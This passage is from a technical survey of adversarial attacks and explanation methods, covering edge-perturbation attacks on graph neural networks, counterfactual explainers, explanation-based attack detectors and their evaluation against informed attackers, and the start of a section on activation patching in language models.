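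Elimadi then looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. The method ranks all 32,491 connections by estimated importance and keeps only the top ones working normally. The rest carry the values they would have if the two names were swapped. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's normal performance that it recovers. The table shows the smallest circuit tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

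| Required faithfulness | Connections in the ordinary model | Connections in the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Having fewer features thus meant a smaller circuit only when the circuit had to be very faithful. At 95% faithfulness, the ordinary model needed about half of its connections and the robust model about 6%. All four robust models that passed the paper's checks had smaller circuits than the ordinary model at 90% and 95%, and so did a robust model trained on a different text dataset.

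The exact ratios deserve less weight because they depend on the 90% threshold. With 1,000 connections, the ordinary model's circuit was 87% faithful and the robust model's was 91%, a small difference, but only the robust model's passed the threshold. The ordinary model's circuit then improved so slowly that it needed 4,000 connections to pass. The robust model's circuit reached 97% with 2,000 connections but fell to 92% with 4,000, so adding connections doesn't always make a circuit more faithful.

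Elimadi also tried a second task, completing a range of years with a plausible later year. The robust model again used fewer features, but it had become worse at the task, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.67. Its simpler features on this task may only reflect a partial loss of ability.

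## Graph neural networks: whether attacks and explanations pick the same edges

In most of the cases so far, an attacker changed values in an input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the salary on a loan application. The input to a graph neural network (GNN) is a graph, which consists of nodes, such as people or scientific papers, and edges that join them, such as friendships or citations. An attack on a GNN can therefore be a short list of edges to add or delete. An explanation can be a short list of edges that influenced the prediction, so researchers can check whether the two lists contain the same edges.

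### How a GNN classifies a node

Many of the experiments use Cora, a network of 2,708 papers with 5,429 citation links. The input records which of 1,433 words each paper uses, and the GNN must assign each paper one of seven topics, such as theory or neural networks. About 81% of the links join two papers on the same topic, so a paper's neighbours are good evidence about its own topic.

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, divide the work of each layer into three steps:

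1. The GNN computes a message for each pair of connected nodes from their current representations, which are lists of numbers.
2. Each node combines the messages from its neighbours, for example by averaging them.
3. Each node updates its own representation using the combined message.

After two layers, a prediction can depend on nodes up to two links away.

A one-layer GNN that sorts papers into two topics illustrates why one edge can matter so much. It gives each paper a score based on its words, positive for theory and negative for neural networks, and then averages that score with the scores of the paper's neighbours. Suppose a paper scores 0.2 and its two neighbours score 0.6 and 0.4.

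| Change | Average score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | Theory |
| Delete the link to the paper scoring 0.6 | 0.3 | Theory |
| Delete both links | 0.2 | Theory |
| Add a link to a paper scoring −2 | −0.2 | Neural networks |

No deletion can change this prediction, because all the existing evidence supports the label "theory". An attacker can change it by adding one link, which brings in new evidence, without altering the paper's text.

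*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, the first attack designed for GNNs of this kind. Nettack can add or delete edges and change the features of nodes. It works on a simplified linear copy of the GNN and repeatedly makes the single change that helps the attack most. It was allowed as many changes as the target node had links, plus two. On Cora, the share of target papers that a graph convolutional network (GCN, a common type of GNN) classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. Linking the targets at random to papers on other topics reduced it only to 61%.

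Zügner and colleagues retrained the GCN on the altered graph before testing it, which makes this a poisoning attack under NIST's definitions. Nettack also worked when the GCN was not retrained. Changing edges had more effect than changing words, and combining the two worked best.

### How GNNExplainer ranks edges

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the GNN's prediction. In an example from Ying and colleagues, a GNN predicts that a person will take up basketball, and the explanation picks out a group of their friends who like ball games.

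Only edges within reach of the GNN's layers can affect a prediction, but even 20 edges have about a million subsets. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, instead of testing every subset. It multiplies the edge by this weight, so a low weight weakens the messages that pass along it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to keep the predicted class likely. A penalty on the total weight keeps the explanation small, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. At the end, the method discards the edges with low weights.

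Ying and colleagues derive this procedure from the following problem:

maximise MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

- Y is the GNN's prediction and S is the candidate subgraph.
- H(Y) is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty. It is fixed once the GNN has finished training.
- H(Y | S) is the uncertainty that remains when the GNN sees only S.
- MI(Y, S) is the mutual information, or how much S reduces the uncertainty.

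Since H(Y) is fixed, the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about Y. With two classes, a subgraph that gives one class a probability of 99% leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, while one that gives each class 50% leaves one bit. The mask solves this problem only approximately, so the subgraph it selects may not be the best one.

GNNExplainer can rank only edges that already exist, because its mask multiplies each edge's value by a weight and a missing edge has the value 0. For the theory paper above, it could list either or both of the existing links but never the missing link that an attacker would add.

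GNNExplainer gives a factual explanation, which describes the evidence for the current prediction. Deleting this evidence may not change the prediction, as the theory paper also shows. A counterfactual explainer looks for a small change to the graph that does change the prediction. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) did this by deleting edges, and found explanations for most nodes on three standard datasets with fewer than three deletions on average. Like GNNExplainer, it can't propose adding a missing edge.

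### Using an attribution method to attack a graph

A gradient can score a missing edge by measuring how the output would change if the edge's value rose slightly above 0. But an edge is either present or absent, so an attacker needs to know the effect of raising the value all the way to 1. Suppose part of a network computes ReLU(x − 0.5), where x is the value of an edge. At x = 0 the gradient is 0, which suggests that the edge doesn't matter, yet adding the edge raises the output from 0 to 0.5. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the actual effects of changing edges and found that some gradients had the wrong sign.

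Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, dealt with this by using integrated gradients to score edges:

score of an edge = (x − x′) × average gradient on the path from x′ to x

Here x is the edge's actual value and x′ is its value in the baseline, the graph where the path starts. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path from 0 to 1 and 1 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, which equals the rise in the output.

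Wu and colleagues used two baselines for integrated gradients: a graph with no edges to score existing edges, and a graph with every possible edge to score missing ones. All the edges change together between the baseline and the actual graph, so the scores are only estimates of what each edge does by itself. To check them, they took one target node, deleted each nearby edge in turn and recorded the change in the prediction. The integrated gradients closely matched these results, while ordinary gradients gave some importance to almost every edge.

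They then used the scores to choose changes in a graph version of Papernot's attack with adversarial saliency maps. They tested it on 100 random nodes each from the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer and a network of political blogs. When the attack used ordinary gradients, the GNN still classified 4%, 6% and 4% of the nodes correctly. With integrated gradients, these figures fell to 0%, 1% and 1%. The more accurate attribution method produced a better attack, but the difference was small because the attack with ordinary gradients already succeeded on at least 94% of the nodes in each network.

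The attacks in this study tended to add edges rather than delete them, and to connect the target to nodes with different features. In one case, the target was a paper with three links. Nettack deleted a link to a paper with similar words and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a defence that, before training, deletes every edge between papers with no words in common. After a Nettack attack on Cora, the defence raised the share of target papers classified correctly from 2.5% to 60%. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.7%. The same rule worked against three other attacks, which suggests that they all choose similar edges. However, none of these attacks was designed to evade the defence.

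### Making changes where the explanation points

Chanda, Heidari Gheshlaghi and Yahya Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, tested whether an attacker can use explanations to choose where to change a graph. They ran GNNExplainer for every node, kept two edges from each explanation, and treated all the nodes at the ends of these edges as important. They then added random edges between important nodes of different classes and deleted random edges between important nodes of the same class.

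On Cora, they compared this with making the same kinds of changes across the whole graph. Changes within the important set caused more errors for all three types of GNN and at every ratio of additions to deletions they tried. This is some evidence that explanations help locate a GNN's weak points. But a random set of nodes of the same size would have been a better control, because concentrating the changes on fewer nodes might do more harm even if those nodes aren't important. They reported this comparison only for Cora and GNNExplainer.

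This attack uses the explanation to choose nodes, then adds random edges between them. These edges were not in the original graph, so they can't have been in any of GNNExplainer's explanations. The experiment therefore suggests that attacks and explanations may involve the same nodes, but it doesn't show that they involve the same edges.

The table shows error rates after the attack with GNNExplainer. In each cell, the first figure is for mostly additions and the second is for mostly deletions. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE handles a node's own features separately from its neighbours' average. PubMed is a larger citation network, with 19,717 papers.

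| Dataset | GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 34.5%, 28.8% | 35.5%, 30.4% | 34.3%, 33.3% |
| CiteSeer | 53.5%, 39.3% | 51.7%, 39.6% | 47.7%, 41.9% |
| PubMed | 38.8%, 23.3% | 38.0%, 23.5% | 44.8%, 23.8% |

Before the attack, the error rates were 18–20% on Cora and 28–31% on CiteSeer. GraphSAGE's error rate on PubMed was 22.7%, so mostly deleting edges left it almost unchanged, while mostly adding them nearly doubled it.

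Chanda and colleagues attribute this to message passing. Deleting an edge within a class removes some helpful information, but adding one between classes mixes the representations of nodes that the GNN needs to keep apart. Cora also has about four times as many edges within classes as between them, so deleting a few within-class edges leaves plenty, while adding a few between-class edges increases their number by a large proportion.

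The same attack did less damage with PGExplainer, which trains a second neural network to produce the explanations. For a GCN on Cora, an attack that mostly added edges produced an error rate of 27.1% when PGExplainer chose the nodes, compared with 35.5% when GNNExplainer did. Across both explainers, adding edges did more harm than deleting them in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The amount of change was below 5% in the runs with mostly additions and well above 5% in those with mostly deletions, which makes additions look even more effective. But Chanda and colleagues define this amount as the difference in the number of edges before and after the attack. Taken literally, this means additions and deletions cancel out, so a graph could change a great deal and still score below 5%. The finding that additions do more harm is convincing because it is so consistent, but the figures don't show how much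 more harm one addition does than one deletion.

### When an attack may only delete edges

In *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared attacks and counterfactual explainers on the same task. For node classification, they used BA-Shapes, an artificial graph of 700 nodes that contains house-shaped patterns. They tested the attack Nettack against CF², an explainer that looks for edges that both support a prediction and change it when deleted. They scored each method by necessity, the share of cases in which deleting its chosen edges changes the prediction.

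When only a few edges were deleted, Nettack scored higher than CF². An attack can thus be better than an explainer at finding a small set of edges that a prediction depends on. However, CF² is not the best explainer to compare with at this size, because Mohammadi and colleagues also found that CF-GNNExplainer does better than CF² when explanations are small, but worse when they are large.

The paper describes Nettack inconsistently. In one passage it changes node features and preserves the graph's structure, but in the next subsection it adds and removes edges by default. The comparison uses a version that can only delete edges within three links of the target. The original Nettack changes both features and edges, and limits its changes so that some statistics of the graph, such as how many links nodes have, stay similar. The BA-Shapes result therefore comes from a restricted version of Nettack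 that can't add edges, although adding them is usually its main strength.

The second comparison had the opposite result. It used Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, and the GNN predicted whether each one causes genetic mutations. GCFExplainer searches for a small collection of counterfactual molecules that can explain predictions across the whole dataset. Its collection had a close counterfactual for more of the molecules than that of an attack called Meta Attack, and the average distance was smaller. Meta Attack is designed to reduce a model's overall performance, not to produce a varied set of small changes. The result is therefore better evidence of the two methods' different goals than of whether attacks and explanations find the same weaknesses.

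Neither experiment counted how many edges the methods had in common. Two methods can each change a prediction by deleting two edges without choosing the same two.

### An applicant with too few links

An explainer that can only delete edges sometimes cannot find a counterfactual. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an artificial loan dataset, where applicants get a loan if their income is above 5 and they have more than three links to other people. Alice has an income of 6 but only three links, so the model rejects her. Adding one link would get her the loan, while deleting links would only take her further from approval.

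Under Freiesleben's definition, the added link is an attack if Alice invents the contact but not if she really gains one, because the approval is a mistake only when the contact is invented.

ATEX-CF is designed to find such changes. It considers deleting the existing edges near the target and adding edges taken from an attack called GOttack, which looks for nodes whose position in the graph makes them useful for causing errors. ATEX-CF gives each candidate edge a value between −1 and 1, where a high value adds the edge and a low value deletes it. The search tries to change the prediction with few edits, and it penalises large changes in how many edges nodes have or how tightly their neighbours are connected. Finally, the method removes any edit that isn't needed to keep the new prediction.

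### The hypothesis and its proof

Zhang and colleagues justify this design by hypothesizing that the edges a successful attack adds are highly similar to the counterfactual explanation of the original prediction. They refer to a proof in their appendix.

The argument starts from the margin, the lead of the target's true class over its closest rival. The gradient of the margin with respect to each edge estimates how much changing that edge would reduce the lead. A gradient attack picks the edges with the largest gradients among those whose change should reduce the lead. Zhang and colleagues assume that the counterfactual explanation consists of the edges with the largest gradients, and conclude that the attack and the explanation pick the same edges.

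This argument does not prove the hypothesis, because its last step assumes what has to be shown. The same appendix defines a counterfactual explanation differently, as a minimal set of edits that changes the prediction, and such a set need not contain the edges with the largest gradients. If the margin is 1 and three possible edits reduce it by 1.1, 0.6 and 0.5, the first edit alone is a minimal set, but so are the second and third together. An attacker who makes the most effective edit first would need only that one, so the attack would share no edits with an explanation made up of the other two.

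To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues assume that each edit has less effect as more edits accumulate, and infer that there is only one minimal set. The assumption doesn't imply this, because there would still be two minimal sets even if the second and third edits together reduced the margin by 1.05 instead of 1.1.

The argument also uses gradients to predict the effect of adding a whole edge, and Wu and colleagues and Zügner and colleagues had both found such predictions unreliable. The effect isn't linear, because adding an edge in a GCN also changes how much weight the node gives to its other neighbours. The appendix is better read as a reason an attack and an explanation might agree when both follow the same gradients.

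The experiment in the appendix doesn't test the hypothesis directly either. Zhang and colleagues attacked 280 papers from Cora that a GCN had classified correctly, with a budget of five edits, and changed the prediction for 225 of them. They then ran GNNExplainer on the graph after the attack instead of comparing the attack with a counterfactual explanation of the original graph, because most counterfactual explainers can't add edges.

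| Measure of similarity between attack and explanation | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (lower is more similar) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Largest shared subgraph (higher is more similar) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of graph embeddings (higher is more similar) | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The added edges are already part of the graph, so GNNExplainer can select them. If an attack succeeds, the new prediction probably depends on those edges, so a reasonable explainer should tend to highlight them. This is useful for anyone who wants to use GNNExplainer as a detector, but it doesn't show that the edges resembled an explanation before the attack. There is also no comparison with random edges near the target, which would partly overlap with the explanation by chance.

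Embeddings summarise a graph as a list of numbers, and two graphs can have similar embeddings without sharing edges. The measure that depends most directly on shared structure, the largest shared subgraph, reached only 0.33 even for successful attacks.

### When additions beat deletions

Two other results in the appendix do hold, but only for a simplified GNN in which the neighbours' contributions add up and every neighbour supports the current class. First, deletions can't change the prediction while at least one neighbour remains, if the node's own contribution plus its weakest neighbour's is more than zero. Second, if the current score is m and each available new edge lowers it by at least γ, then m/γ additions, rounded up, are enough to change the prediction.

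The theory paper example is consistent with both results. The paper's score and its neighbours' scores add up to 1.2, and the new link lowers this total by 2, so one addition is enough to make it negative. In real graphs, a node's neighbours often have scores with opposite signs, and deleting a link can then work too. If a paper scores −0.1 and its two neighbours score 0.6 and −0.3, the total is 0.2, and deleting the link to the first neighbour lowers it to −0.4.

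Zhang and colleagues ran CF-GNNExplainer on papers from Cora to show that deletions often fail in practice. It found explanations for only 54 of 280 correctly classified papers (19%) and 76 of 220 misclassified ones (35%). But a failed search doesn't prove that no deletion would work. The failure rate also seems to depend heavily on the set-up, since CF-GNNExplainer changed 49% of predictions on Cora in the study's main experiments.

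The next table gives the share of a GCN's predictions that each method changed with at most five edits. Tree-Cycles is an artificial graph that contains rings, Chameleon is a network in which neighbours usually belong to different classes, and ogbn-arxiv contains 169,343 computer-science papers.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | Nettack | ATEX-CF | Edges ATEX-CF added and deleted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
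| BA-Shapes | 64% | 64% | 83% | 1.21 and 0.03 |
| Tree-Cycles | 49% | 58% | 58% | 0.69 and 0.60 |
| Loan-Decision | 45% | 34% | 68% | 0.38 and 0.89 |
| Cora | 49% | 53% | 72% | 0.90 and 0.73 |
| Chameleon | 39% | 51% | 84% | 1.16 and 0.48 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 45% | 86% | 90% | 0.92 and 0.28 |

Zhang and colleagues call this share the misclassification rate, but it includes every change from the model's original prediction, even those that correct a mistake. ATEX-CF changed the most predictions on every dataset except Tree-Cycles, where C2Explainer, another explainer that can add edges, changed 74% of them with about three edits on average.

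ATEX-CF also needed far fewer edits than Nettack, which always used all five. This comparison is less informative, since ATEX-CF removes unnecessary edits at the end and Nettack doesn't. ATEX-CF scored well on plausibility too, but that score uses the same two penalties the method is designed to minimise. Neither penalty would rule out a citation from an old paper to one that hadn't been written yet.

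Comparing methods doesn't isolate the effect of adding edges, because the methods also search in different ways. A better test is to vary how much an addition counts toward the budget within ATEX-CF. On Cora, with a budget of five, ATEX-CF changed 69% of predictions when additions and deletions counted equally. It changed 43% when a single addition exceeded the budget, so that only deletions were possible.

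How the method chooses which edges to add also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the candidates from GOttack with random ones, ATEX-CF changed 46% of predictions, hardly more than with deletions alone. With candidates from Nettack, it changed 67%. This comparison is better evidence than the proof for a link between attacks and explanations, because it shows that an attack can supply edges that a counterfactual explainer would otherwise miss.

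Deletions are still useful. ATEX-CF used more deletions than additions on the loan data, even though Alice's case calls for an addition. One likely reason is that many applicants start out approved, and removing their links can get them rejected.

### How many edges can be the same

A factual explanation of the original graph can include only edges already in that graph, so it cannot overlap with the edges an attack adds. On Cora, Nettack's five edits consisted on average of 3.86 additions and 1.14 deletions, so GNNExplainer's explanation of the original graph could have included at most 23% of the attacked edges. GOttack made 0.30 deletions on average, so its limit is 6%.

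Across the six datasets, this limit ranges from 5% to 40% for Nettack and from 0% to 15% for GOttack. The actual overlap may be much lower, because an attack can delete edges that the explanation doesn't include. None of these studies measured the actual overlap on the original graph.

A defender who inspects only the existing edges will therefore miss most of the changes these attacks make. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, and only 5,429 of them are linked. To find which missing edges would change a prediction if added, the defender needs a method that can score them, such as integrated gradients with a suitable baseline or a counterfactual explainer that can add edges.

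Such explainers are becoming more common. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) introduces one that can add or delete edges and change node features. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that explainers limited to deletions can only return part of the original graph, and describes several newer methods without this limit. Some still restrict which edges can be added. According to *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), C2Explainer can add only edges from a larger graph chosen in advance.

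An explainer that can add edges can in principle produce explanations identical to attacks. It is still unknown how often an explainer and an attack would pick the same edges if they searched independently. Results from ATEX-CF can't show this, because it chooses the edges it adds from those an attack has already proposed.

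## Tampered inputs: whether explanations can detect them

Once an attacker has added an edge to a graph, an explainer can rank that edge like any other. If the edge caused a wrong prediction, a faithful explanation of that prediction should rank it highly.

A defender who already suspects a prediction could use its explanation to locate the tampering. A system could also explain every prediction automatically and raise an alarm when an explanation looks wrong, but then the defender has to know how explanations of tampered inputs differ from ordinary ones. A ranking of edges alone isn't enough for this, because an explainer ranks some edge highest for every node, including nodes that nobody has tampered with.

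### Influence and origin

Even a perfect explainer can fail to single out a planted edge. For example, the one-layer GNN adds up the scores of a paper and its neighbours and classifies the paper as theory if the total is positive. Suppose a theory paper scores 0.2 and is linked to three papers that score 0.9, 0.6 and −1.2. The total is 0.5, so the GNN classifies it correctly. An attacker then adds a link to a paper that scores −1.0.

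| Links in the graph | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All four | −0.5 | Neural networks |
| All except the planted link | 0.5 | Theory |
| All except the genuine link to the paper scoring −1.2 | 0.7 | Theory |
| Only the planted link | −0.8 | Neural networks |
| Only the genuine link to the paper scoring −1.2 | −1.0 | Neural networks |

A factual explanation limited to one link would contain the genuine link, which supports the wrong answer more strongly than the planted one does. A counterfactual explanation could contain either, since deleting either restores the right answer. Both explanations would be accurate, but they describe how much each link influences the prediction, not who added it. An inspector still has to judge whether a highly ranked link belongs in the graph, for example by checking whether one paper really cites the other.

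### Planted citations

Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, tested how well GNNExplainer locates planted edges in the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer. They used a version of Nettack that only adds edges to the target node, up to the number it already had (its degree). They attacked 40 nodes of each degree, and about 95% of the attacks succeeded. They then ran GNNExplainer on the altered graph and looked for the planted edges among its 15 highest-ranked edges.

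Their main measure is NDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1. A planted edge at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.43 for fourth and 0.25 for fifteenth. NDCG is the sum of these points divided by what the sum would be if the planted edges held the top ranks.

For papers with few links, the average score was about 0.4. If there is only one planted edge, a score of 0.4 places it between fourth and fifth, so an inspector would read three or four genuine edges before reaching it. But the average would also be 0.4 if the planted edge ranked first for 40% of papers and was missing from the top 15 for the rest.

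The version that Fan, Xu and colleagues published in 2023 gives figures that are easier to interpret, for 40 targets of varying degree. On CiteSeer, the top five edges included 38% of the planted ones, and the top 15 included 66%. On Cora, the figures were 27% and 64%. An inspector who checked all 15 edges for a Cora paper would find, on average, about two planted edges and 13 genuine ones.

GNNExplainer did worse on papers with more links. One likely reason is that these papers have more genuine edges that could fill the 15 places. For a paper with very few links, 15 edges may cover much of the part of the graph that can affect the prediction, so the list could include a planted edge even if the explainer is poor at identifying important edges.

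Fan and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer has potential as an inspection tool, but a much simpler method would have done better in their experiment. If the attacker used the whole budget, half of the target's links were planted. An inspector who listed all the target's links in random order, ahead of all other edges, would score about 0.8 for a paper that originally had one or two links, and more than 0.6 for one that had ten. This works only because every planted edge touched the target, but GNNExplainer didn't have to find more distant edges either.

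It is also unclear how far GNNExplainer's ranking reflects what caused the error. The table shows the NDCG for three attacks. In the ACM network, a link means that two papers share an author. The random attack links the target to arbitrary papers on the wrong topic the attacker wants the GNN to predict.

| Attack | CiteSeer | Cora | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Nettack | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
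| Gradient attack | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Nettack changed the prediction for at least 98% of targets on each network, compared with 56–64% for random edges. If GNNExplainer ranked edges mainly by how much they contributed to the error, Nettack's edges should rank clearly higher than random ones. They did on ACM, but hardly at all on the two citation networks. The gradient attack showed the opposite pattern.

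### Statistics that reveal an attack

To help detect attacks, *DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021) studies what they do to a graph instead of explaining individual predictions. A GCN multiplies the message between two linked nodes by 1/√(d₁d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are their degrees. If the target has four links, a neighbour with one link gets a weight of 0.5, while a neighbour with 100 links gets only 0.05. An attacker therefore gains most by linking the target to papers that have few links.

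From formulas like this, Zhu and colleagues predicted that Nettack and Meta Attack would favour nodes with few links and would give the target more neighbours in common with other nodes. They computed 17 statistics for each node and its surroundings, such as how many links it has and how often it lies on the shortest path between two other nodes. From these, a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learned to tell attacked nodes from untouched ones.

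Four of the statistics worked almost as well as all 17. With four, accuracy was 81–91% for Nettack, 91–97% for Meta Attack and 96–98% for GradArgmax, an attack that in this experiment could only delete two links. The GradArgmax result is less impressive than it looks, because on the citation networks most of its successful attacks left the target with no links, which is easy to notice.

An analyst can understand such an alarm because it refers to properties like the number of links. But Zhu and colleagues tested only standard attacks that had changed the prediction. Nettack already tries to preserve the graph's overall degree distribution, and the detector worked because it used statistics for the target's own surroundings. An attacker who knew which statistics the detector used would have a reason to preserve those too.

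### Unusual explanations of images

Because many attacks on images alter almost every pixel slightly, detectors for images check whether the explanation as a whole looks unusual.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used SHAP to score the neurons in the layer just before a network's output. For CIFAR-10, each of the layer's 64 neurons gets a score for each of the ten classes, or 640 scores per image. A second network learned to recognise attacked images from these scores. In one example, the scores for an attacked photograph of a car kept part of the pattern typical of cars and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the attack had changed the non-robust features and left the robust ones in place.

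The detector gave an attacked image a higher suspicion score than an ordinary one 96.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on MNIST. It did about as well on kinds of attack left out of its training (96.5% and 97.3%), so it had learned more than patterns specific to the attacks it was trained on.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, measured the importance of each pixel by setting it to zero and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The scores were more spread out for attacked images than for ordinary ones. They suspect this is because attacks move an image into a region where the network's output is unstable. The difference disappeared when the attack made the network very confident in its wrong answer, so the final method also measures how pixels affect neurons in the middle layers.

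The next table shows the share of attacks this detector caught at two false-alarm rates. PGD repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps.

| Network and dataset | False alarms | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 86% | 96% | 82% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 66% | 75% | 81% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 7% | 21% | 31% |

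The detector did worse on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, and a different type of network. It missed most attacks when it was limited to false alarms on 1% of ordinary images. The false alarm rate matters in practice because attacks are usually rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a 5% rate means about 50 false alarms for each attack, even if the detector catches every attack.

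Researchers have also tested detection on tabular data. *Extending XReason* (2025) used logical explanations to check a classifier that labels network traffic as normal or an intrusion. An attack changed the prediction for 2,821 of 8,853 records, and the method flagged 1,731 of these, or 61%. This figure covers only successful attacks, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary traffic the method would flag. *FeatureLens* (2025) is closer to DeepInsight in approach and detects attacked images from 51 statistics, including measures of texture and edge density.

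### The face-recognition detector

The most disputed of these detectors comes from Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. They reasoned that a network should recognise a face from features that people also use, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, while an attack works through neurons that have no clear meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the neurons that respond to each feature. For the nose, for example, these are the neurons that change when someone pastes in a different nose and stay about the same when the nose remains but the rest of the face changes.
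2. Make a copy of the network that strengthens these neurons and weakens the others.
3. Run both networks on each photograph, and flag the photograph if they name different people.

Across seven kinds of attack, the detector caught 94% of attacked photographs and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary ones. An earlier method, which compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%. The detector's first step looks for neurons in both directions. With only one of the two tests, the false-alarm rate rose to 20% or 31%, depending on which was used.

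Other comparisons in the paper make the role of the facial features less clear. Weakening the other neurons, without strengthening those for facial features, still caught 89% of attacks on average, with 7.9% false alarms. Strengthening alone caught less than 20% of attacks that use a patch or printed glasses. Much of the detector's success could therefore come from disturbing the network, since an attacked image may be more sensitive to any disturbance. A comparison with a copy that strengthened an equally small but random set of neurons would have helped test this.

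Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, re-evaluated the detector and found that its detection rate fell to 0%, lower than its rate of false alarms on ordinary photographs. The attacker ignored the detector when altering the photographs and could change each pixel by only a third of the usual limit. The 0% is a rate per completed attack, which could include several attempts, so a persistent attacker always got through, though the detector may have caught some altered photographs. Carlini also points out that Tao and colleagues hadn't stated what they assumed an attacker would know or be able to do, which makes it hard to say what 94% detection protects against.

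Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) defend the detector in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They argue that Carlini counted only the attacks the detector missed, and that it catches his examples with a different setting for how much it strengthens neurons. They support the second claim with a few photographs.

In a larger test, reported in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) couldn't reproduce the original results with the published value of 60. On six tests in which Tao and colleagues had reported detection rates of 85–98%, Ma and Ye got 19–66%. They matched the original figures only by choosing a different value for most types of attack, from 8 for patches to 19 for glasses. A defender would have to know the type of attack in advance to choose the right value.

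With a value of 5, the detector caught all 1,320 altered photographs that had fooled the original network. But it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the network still recognised correctly. These had also been through the attack, so 92% isn't quite the false-alarm rate for ordinary photographs. Still, flagging 92% of all photographs at random would catch 92% of attacks, so catching every attack is weak evidence that the detector can distinguish attacks from other photographs. Ma and Ye also found that results varied with the operating system and the software running the network. Their work casts doubt on the original detection rates at least as much as it answers Carlini.

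### Careless and informed attackers

Most of the detection rates above come from tests with careless attackers, who use a standard attack without considering whether anyone will inspect the input. An informed attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool it and the classifier together. The rates are a reasonable guide to how often a detector would catch someone who runs a well-known attack unchanged, but a poor guide to security against someone with a reason to study the system.

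Fidel and colleagues left testing against attackers who know about the detector to future work. They note that SHAP values are not differentiable, so an attacker can't directly compute gradients through the explanation. This might make an attack harder to design, but Carlini's attacker succeeded against the face detector without taking it into account.

Fan and colleagues tested an attack designed to fool a GNN while hiding its edges from GNNExplainer. It changed the prediction for every target on all three networks, even though they argue that the two aims conflict, because an edge that causes the wrong prediction should appear in its explanation. Its edges were also harder to find than those of the gradient attack that ignored the explainer, with NDCG falling from 0.47 to 0.36 on CiteSeer, from 0.43 to 0.36 on Cora and from 0.38 to 0.24 on ACM.

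On CiteSeer and Cora, the explainer's top 15 edges still included about 64–65% of the planted ones, and the informed attack's NDCG was only slightly lower than Nettack's, a difference well within the variation between runs. The effect was clearest on ACM, where NDCG was about half of Nettack's. A similar attack on PGExplainer, tested on CiteSeer, reduced NDCG from 0.23 to 0.16. An attacker who put too much weight on hiding the edges changed fewer predictions, so an explainer can make an informed attacker's task somewhat harder. In these tests, however, the attacker could hide the edges better without losing any successful attacks.

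In recent work on other kinds of detector, testing against attackers who know about the detector is standard. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector built for one network to work on another, warns that detectors can often fail against aware attackers even when they look reliable against unaware ones, and includes aware attackers in its final evaluation. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) detects attacks from inconsistencies between a network's layers. Against an attacker with full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector, robust accuracy using the detector alone was only 21–23%, with false alarms held at 5%.

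## Language models: locating the parts that an attack exploits

The detectors described so far can only flag a suspicious input. If an explanation also identified the part of the model that an attack depends on, a developer might be able to repair that part. Several teams have tried this with language models.

### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from some tokens to others, and neurons, which process the information at each token separately.

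Researchers use activation patching to find out which heads matter for a task. They run the model on one input, replace a head's output with the output it had on a different input, and let the rest of the computation continue. The head's importance is the difference between two scores:

importance = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

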